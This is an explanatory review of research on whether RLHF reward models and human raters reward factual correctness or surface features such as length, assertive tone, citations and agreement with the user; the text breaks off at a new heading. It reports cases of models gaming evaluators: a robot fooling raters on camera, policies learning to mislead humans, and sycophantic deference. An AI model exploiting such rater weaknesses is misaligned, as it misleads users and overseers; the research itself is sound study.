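# Whether language-model reward models track factual correctness or persuasive surface features

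## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for one to track correctness?

A reward model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on a record of choices between answers, then use its scores to train other language models. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices are called raters, though in many current datasets another language model does the rating. The policy is the model that writes the answers and is trained to score well.

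Raters care whether an answer is true, but they also react to how it sounds, how long it is and whether it agrees with them. These are surface features, meaning properties that can change while the answer's correctness stays the same. A score fitted to raters' choices may therefore track correctness, the surface features that usually accompany it, or a mixture of the two. What the score tracks determines what the policy will learn to do.

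### From comparisons to a score

The method took its modern form in 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network to those choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the agent's behaviour to raise the network's output. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper accurately describes the fitted reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", because the network estimates whatever best accounts for people's choices.

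Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to language and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons), and the researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

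The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose, so a two-point lead for the chosen answer gives a loss of 0.13 and a two-point lead for the rejected one gives 2.13. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant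 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 on its own carries no information about quality.

The formula contains no term for ground truth. In *Lecture 2* of an accompanying course, Lambert illustrates the data with two one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more, while the other says only that light interacts with the atmosphere. The rater picks the first, which is both more informative and better written, and the record does not show which property led to the choice. A model could fit this comparison by rewarding explanation or by rewarding technical vocabulary. Only pairs in which the better explanation does not also use more technical vocabulary can distinguish the two, and a dataset may contain few of those.

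Developers use the finished reward model for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also mentions filtering data and selecting among candidate answers at inference time. The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Instead of training a reward model, some developers prompt a general language model, called an LLM judge, to grade responses. One influential prompt, which Lambert reproduces, lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. Accuracy is one of the six, and length may still have an effect despite the instruction. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) discusses both judges and reward models under "feedback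 fidelity", meaning whether the signal rewards the behaviour it is meant to promote.

### Correctness, judgment and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that discussions of RLHF often conflate: the correctness of an answer, a human rater's judgment of it, and the reward model's score, which imitates that judgment. In practice, the rater is usually one person with limited time. Error can enter when the rater judges the answer or when the reward model imitates the judgment. The three quantities diverged in the paper's experiment on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset.

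Human raters can misjudge whether a task was done correctly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The raters were fooled, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have been wrong too. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

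For text, labels can differ from the truth partly because of the instructions labelers receive. When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked labelers to prioritise the other two only in the final evaluations. The training labels were therefore not meant to measure accuracy alone.

It also matters whether raters err at random or make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, and mistakes of that kind average out as comparisons accumulate, but shared mistakes don't. If 62 of every 100 raters pick a confident falsehood over a hedged truth, the best-fitting score puts the falsehood about half a point ahead, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

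Error can also enter between the human judgment and the reward model's score. On average, reward models imitate human judgments fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. But an average over ordinary pairs of answers can hide failures on particular kinds of pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked people to choose between the versions. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the model tended to reward features that these people mildly disliked.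 Each majority came from only three people, and some of the gap may reflect differences between them and the people who labeled the training data, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

A reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained model it starts from, not just on raters' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The difference must have come from the base models. This question is about values and has no correct answer, but there is no obvious reason why pretraining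 would influence only scores that involve values.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. More comparisons and better fitting can bring the score closer to the judgment, but they cannot correct a mistaken judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already warned that evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it shows only that the fit succeeded, not whether the ratings capture what anyone cares about.

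### Two tests of tracking

A score tracks correctness to the extent that it changes when correctness changes and everything else stays fixed. Checking this takes two experiments.

A reward model that tracks correctness should pass two tests. In the truth test, the experimenter makes a correct answer false but keeps its tone, length and layout, and the score should fall. In the style test, the experimenter keeps the claim but changes the presentation. The score should then change little, and never enough for presentation to outweigh truth. Both tests are needed, because a model that gives every answer the same score passes the style test, and a model that adds one point for truth and ten for length passes the truth test.

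The style test allows a score to respond to some differences in style, such as hedging. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues say a good score should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Hedging should therefore slightly lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong one's. The researchers tested five reward models on answers prefixed with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five significantly preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that adding a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical response raises its score.

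A reward model can score correct answers higher on average without tracking correctness at all. Scoring a large set of answers and checking for this correlation would therefore be a much easier test, but not a sufficient one. Suppose a reward model gives long answers one point and short answers zero, whether or not they are true, and that 80% of the correct answers in the test set are long, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. Correct answers will average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, but making a correct answer false without changing its length would not change its score. The correlation also depends on the habits of whoever wrote the answers, and it disappears once a policy learns to write long wrong answers.

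Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, built a case of this sort where they could be confident of the right result. They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, but a plain comparison of averages suggested that starting with a vowel lowered it, and the apparent effect grew as the share of misspelled words rose. Asking a language model to rewrite each review with a different first letter did not fix this, because the rewriter also corrected the spelling. They solved the problem by rewriting each rewrite again and comparing the two rewritten versions. Both had clean spelling, and the estimated effect of a vowel was near zero.

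The correction assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the other effects. These assumptions could well fail for the truth test. An answer made false on purpose may also become less specific or less plausible, and a reward model could respond to those changes. Reber and colleagues concede that whether the two versions differ in only one respect is ultimately a subjective judgment.

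### A worked example

A simple reward model might give an answer 2 points for being correct, 1.5 for an assertive tone and 1 for length. Real reward models are not sums of three terms, but research on them uses similar weighted features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward model from rubric features with readable coefficients. The fitted coefficient on sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of correcting their factual errors) was positive, even though the written principles behind the preference labels discourage it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal as a weighted set of quality dimensions, under which an answer to a knowledge question typically cannot win if it contains a factual error, however polite it is.

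| Answer | Correctness | Tone | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged, short | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, assertive, short | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, assertive, long | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Correct, assertive, long | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct, hedged, short answer has a 62% chance of beating the wrong assertive one, but only a 38% chance if the wrong answer is also long. Correctness has the largest single weight in this score, but tone and length together outweigh it, so a wrong answer can still score higher. The truth test would not reveal this problem. When two answers have the same style, the correct one scores 2 points higher, which gives it an 88% chance of winning, so this score would rank every pair correctly on a benchmark made only of style-matched pairs.

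Picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes this worse. Suppose that on a hard question the policy writes a correct, hedged, short answer 90% of the time and a wrong, assertive, long one 10% of the time, and the reward model prefers the wrong one for its style. A single draw is wrong 10% of the time. Best-of-4 returns the wrong answer whenever at least one of the four draws is wrong, which happens 34% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 81% of the time. If the policy could also produce a correct, assertive, long answer, selection would tend to pick that one and help. So selection should do the most harm on questions where the policy can change its style more easily than it can get the answer right.

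Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the general effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human raters, fitting smaller ones to its choices, and optimising against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that when the amount of preference data is the limiting factor, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number increases the gain by about 41%. In both studies the "true" reward is itself a reward model. The studies measure how the gap between judgment and score grows under optimisation, so a policy that exploited the raters' own mistakes would appear to keep improving by this kind of measure.

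A score can also track correctness without representing it. On questions that raters can check, their verdicts mostly agree with the facts, so a score that reports the facts and one that predicts what a human would conclude can give the same numbers and pass the same tests. In a later debate, these are called a "direct translator" and a "human simulator", respectively.

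## Do human raters mistake confident or heavily cited answers for correct ones?

Crowdworkers tend to overlook factual errors in confident answers. Members of the public seem to give an irrelevant citation almost as much credit as a relevant one. Researchers rating answers about scientific literature judge citations better, but they also have biases.

### How much factual errors count in an overall rating

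The evidence on confidence starts with *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected two kinds of judgment on the same 900 texts. Four language models and some human writers had produced the texts in response to requests to summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, and inconsistency (misreporting information from the request).

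The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Each weight estimates how far the overall score falls when that error is present, and Lasso sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest weight, and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones, so an answer lost more for declining a request than for getting something wrong. The other four errors each occurred in under 1% of texts, too rarely to tell whether raters care about them.

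The low weight on factual errors may mean that raters noticed them and didn't mind much, or that raters missed them. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, and the people marking errors agreed with one another much less on factuality (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on refusals (0.94). Random marking mistakes push a regression weight towards zero, so the difficulty of marking factual errors probably explains some of the difference between the two weights.

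Asking about factuality separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch should make a text less relevant but no less accurate, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the mismatched texts. Their overall impression of a text seems to have affected how they judged its facts.

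The checklist did have some effect on overall scores. Scores from people who used it to mark errors correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from people who had never seen it.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the tone. They generated 1,500 texts from five models, adding an instruction to most of the requests. The model was told either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic", to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Raters saw only the resulting text. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes a model makes, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves.

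| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers by how often they contained factual errors. The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Complex language had no comparable effect, since both groups found errors less often in complex texts than in simple ones (4.4% against 5.1% for the crowdworkers and 18.6% against 25.0% for the researchers).

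Crowdworkers reported far too few errors even with no added instruction. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay made this difficult. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts they checked, and median earnings across the experiments were a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater has under three minutes to read a request and check two answers for every error on the list. Someone who looked up each claim in a set of step-by-step instructions would earn much less per hour.

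The experiment does not isolate the effect of style, because the hidden instructions changed more than the presentation. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above and report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. But the remaining cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. Sometimes they also changed the subject. One cautious response to a question about making sloe gin included a disclaimer of limited knowledge and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A cleaner experiment would reword a single false statement.

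The researchers' own counts are also small. Their percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The stronger result is that the gap between the crowdworkers' rate and the researchers' widens from about 5 points for cautious texts to 22 for assertive ones. By a rough calculation, that increase is about twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

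Tone affected the crowdworkers' judgments of factual accuracy, but these rates don't show that they were better at finding real errors in cautious texts. Some of their 7.1% may be false alarms, because hesitant wording makes readers suspicious.

A third group of raters scored the texts for assertiveness, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Raters may like assertive answers, or they may perceive good answers as assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say the direction is hard to determine. The form also labelled the question "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the response was, and a rater could reasonably call a more accurate answer more persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of how tone affects ratings. Instructions to be assertive raised perceived quality slightly, and instructions to be cautious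 produced the lowest-rated texts. This is consistent with the reward models Fein and colleagues tested, which preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it may reassure them even if they never check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with a randomised experiment. In it, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers added no links, one link or five after the chatbot had written each answer, so the links could not affect whether it was right. For some participants the links came from a web search on the answer, and for others they were drawn at random from searches on other people's questions.

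Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the links were random, but they trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

However, participants checked the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%, and checking meant only hovering the mouse over a link to see the web address. When people checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no links, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Seeing the address was apparently enough to remove the trust that links otherwise added. The people who checked may already have been suspicious, though, since Ding and colleagues assigned the links at random but let participants decide whether to check them.

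*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 choices between answers, instead of trust ratings, on a public website. Visitors asked anything they liked, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

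For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited page with the claim it accompanied. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage in either would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters would often have had to open and read the page to notice that a citation was irrelevant, because some pages were loosely related to the claim and in other cases the answering model had drawn an inference that departed subtly from the source.

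Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and better searching is an obvious alternative explanation for why voters preferred answers with more citations. One model won 63.9% of its contests with a large search window and 57.6% with a medium one, and larger windows also produced more citations. Voters may have liked what the extra searching added to the answer. The randomised experiment supports the idea that links add credibility by their presence alone, but it found no gain from having five links instead of one, so much of the advantage of long citation lists on the website may come from better content.

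These votes were not meant to measure correctness. Only 19.3% of the prompts were simple factual lookups, and on those the coefficient for length fell to 0.156. Still, voters can strongly prefer one system over another that does about equally well on factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored 90.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short questions with known answers, and won 67% of its contests on the website. A small GPT-4o model with search scored 91.2% on the same test but won 29% of its contests. Voters may have had good reasons for their choices, such as better analysis or clearer explanations, but a reward model trained on those choices would learn mostly about these qualities rather than correctness.

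### Researchers judging scientific answers

Expert raters appear to treat citations differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, and gathered 20,832 votes. They began with 102 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. They repeated the citation analysis on a random sample of 3,000 votes.

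| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues, public voters | Zhao and colleagues, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down answers whose citations didn't. The number of citations hardly mattered to them, and length mattered less than half as much as it did to the public. The coefficient sizes are only roughly comparable, because each depends on how much the feature varies within its own dataset. The change of sign for unsupportive citations, which the public favoured, is harder to dismiss.

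Expertise probably explains part of the difference, since a researcher may know the cited paper or be able to tell whether it could plausibly support the claim. But the platforms also differ in several other ways. On the scientific one, both models received the same thirty passages from the literature, so a longer list of citations did not indicate a better search. The organisers also removed headings, bullet points and bold text, and the citations were to academic papers instead of arbitrary web pages. To isolate the effect of expertise, the public and the researchers would have to judge the same answers.

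The researchers' votes were also fairly consistent. A second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and researchers who repeated their judgments after at least two weeks agreed with themselves 94% of the time. However, consistent votes can still be inaccurate. Checking whether a citation supports a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true either, since the cited paper may be wrong or a true claim may have a bad reference.

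Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and asked four language models to choose between the same pairs of answers. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general models used as LLM judges. The fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically as a reward model, but it picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The figures below show how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources.

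| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

The negative effect of citation count on researchers seems to conflict with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found in data from the same platform. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues estimated citation count and source diversity together. When diversity is held fixed, extra citations mostly repeat sources already cited, which researchers may find tiresome. Their model also accounted for which system wrote each answer and how much unique content the answer contained, which may be why length lost its effect.

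All four models favoured diverse citations more than the researchers did, even though none of them could open a source. The three general models strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic did not, which suggests that specialised training can remove a length preference. However, it penalised the number of citations more than three times as heavily as people did. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore introduces different biases, which vary by model.

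Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scientific questions with ratings from 31 PhD annotators. These experts again preferred answers with diverse citations (+11.7 points) and penalised those with more citations (−6.5). They also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list (−10.1), which the LLM judges did not penalise comparably. But longer answers gained 21.4 points with the experts, far more than with any of the general models. All the answers came from the same two systems, so some other difference between the systems may explain part of this effect, but expert raters may still be influenced by length.

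These are all correlations, but the study also includes direct interventions, on the language models only. The researchers damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer itself. Shuffling the words in titles or replacing publication years with wrong ones lowered all four models' preference for that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the models. Yet the swapped addresses would be a serious fault for a reader who wanted to check a claim. Wrong past years also lowered preference more than future years did, although a future publication date is plainly impossible. The models' preferences changed when the references were damaged, but the size of the change did not track how serious the fault was.

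### What time, practice and help can do

Neither arena had an answer key, so neither can show how often its raters were wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measured this using 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Online workers with no special training in fact-checking then checked the sentences using web searches. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time.

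Five or six people on average judged each sentence, and taking their majority verdict raised accuracy to 80.6%. If each rater had a 75% chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall means that raters tend to get the same sentences wrong, and adding more raters does little to correct these mistakes.

Accuracy improved more as workers gained experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers after further rounds of the task, unaided individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%. They attribute the improvement to practice, but the workers had also slowed down, from about 2.4 minutes per rating in the first round to 4.6 in the last, an average that includes workers who had AI help. Extra time may account for much of the gain, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

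Tools also helped raters, depending on what they showed. The team built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them its search results and quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%. With its reasoning and verdict added, raters were right about 85% of the time when the system was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters tended to accept a well-argued verdict whether or not it was correct, much as crowdworkers accepted an assertive answer.

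Once the workers had more experience, even the search results and quotations gave no measurable benefit, and seeing the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

So effort and method account for a good part of rater error. Ordinary online workers improved by more than seven points without gaining subject expertise. Expertise probably matters more when the check requires specialist knowledge, such as judging whether a paper supports a claim about its field. The length effect among the ResearchQA experts suggests that expertise doesn't remove every surface preference.

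Raters' time and expertise cost money. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work in about 242 hours, which the researchers valued at $48,500. That is roughly five minutes and $16 per judgment, so 100,000 comparisons at the same rate would cost about $1.6 million. Five minutes is also too short to verify every claim in a detailed legal answer. A developer on a budget will probably buy quicker judgments from less specialised people, who are the most likely to accept a confident tone or a row of links instead of checking.

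## Do raters and reward models prefer agreement to truth?

Raters value both truth and agreement, but they have to choose between them when a user states a false belief. They usually choose a well-explained correction over a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably when the misconception is hard to recognise. In ordinary preference data, answers that wrongly agree with the user are preferred about half of the time or slightly more.

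### What predicted raters' choices in 2023

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants of the time easily deferred to users. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

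"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzes 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice from these comparisons.

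The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, while a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although assertiveness was stronger in some reanalyses. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a difference of only 0.24 between two answers' reward model scores.

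This result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem, because the features recorded whether an answer agreed with the user but not whether the user was right. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 rated it on a three-value scale. If users were mostly right and GPT-4 missed some differences in accuracy, a preference for more accurate answers would appear in the regression as a preference for agreement.

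### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also built a test in which the user is always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two kinds of correction.

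One kind of correction was a single line, such as "That seems wrong to me." The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above these 95% of the time. The one-line corrections gave no reasons, so this may mostly reflect higher scores for answers that include explanations. The other kind was a paragraph explaining why the user was wrong. The reward model usually scored these above the agreeing answer, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing answer higher on about 15 of 33 misconceptions (45%).

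In the human test, five crowdworkers compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction, for 1,330 judgments in all. They were told not to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 samples, and kept the one that scored highest under a closely related reward model. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The 95% and 45% figures therefore estimate how a reward model handles falsehoods optimised to score well, not how often reward models prefer falsehoods among ordinary answers. That makes the figures relevant to what a policy might learn under heavy training.

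Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so the hardest level, which is an eighth of the dataset, consists of claims to which it gave at least a 5% chance. Its reward model probably had similar gaps in knowledge. Some of the claims are also debatable, such as the claim that processed and junk food have made human diets worse. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and concede that some of its statements may be true.

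The crowdworkers were judging replies to other people's misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement. They probably made mistakes because they couldn't tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth, like the raters who missed errors in assertive texts. An experimenter could isolate the effect of agreement by keeping the two answers fixed and changing only what the user claims to believe.

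### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A truthful assistant will often agree with its users, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore takes the validity of the user's claim into account. A language model first labels each claim with one of seven categories, including valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenges a valid one.

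The researchers applied the grader to three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers, and the researchers split each choice into three pairs. After dropping conversations in which the user made no claim, they had 18,060 pairs from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment.

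The table gives the agreeability gap in percentage points. The gap is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
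| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement in all three datasets, often most strongly when the user was right. If a user correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun, the accurate answer agrees, so even raters who cared only about truth would prefer agreement. Only a preference for agreeing with false claims is evidence that raters aren't tracking the truth.

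The datasets differ sharply on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. That slight preference may be due to chance, because the category may contain little more than 100 comparisons, the table's minimum, and a gap based on so few would have a margin of error of around ten points. On invalid factual claims, Community Alignment raters in the United States leaned towards agreement, with a gap of +10.1, but this is based on only about 125 choices.

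Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. They point out that preferred answers were only slightly more likely to show inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But these gaps are small partly because in 80% to 87% of pairs the two answers got the same verdict, and such pairs reveal nothing about what raters prefer. The published shares can be used to work out what happened in the remaining pairs, where exactly one answer had the fault:

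| Dataset | Answer that wrongly agrees wins | Answer that wrongly pushes back wins |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters who tracked the truth would keep both columns well below 50%. These raters penalised answers that contradicted a user who was right, but not answers that agreed with a user who was wrong. In HH-RLHF, wrongly agreeing answers won almost as often as more agreeable answers did in general (59%, excluding ties). This looks less benign than the small gaps suggest. But a wrongly agreeing answer may win for another reason, such as being more helpful on the rest of the request.

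These results depend on how accurately the grader identifies inappropriate agreement. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 answers. All 24 errors were answers that the grader flagged but the human majority did not. On another 99 examples, it matched experts' consensus labels 92.9% of the time. The human labels in both tests were settled after discussion, so they don't show how often people would agree independently.

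Two other language models regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and matched the original grader on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers were tied, in only 54% and 61% of cases. The overall gap stayed positive in every dataset with every grader, so its direction is fairly secure. The results for particular kinds of claim are less secure because they also depend on a language model's opinion of whether the user was right. Grading errors unrelated to raters' choices would pull the win rates reported above towards 50%, so the real preferences may be stronger in both directions.

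### Who is rating, and what they like about agreement

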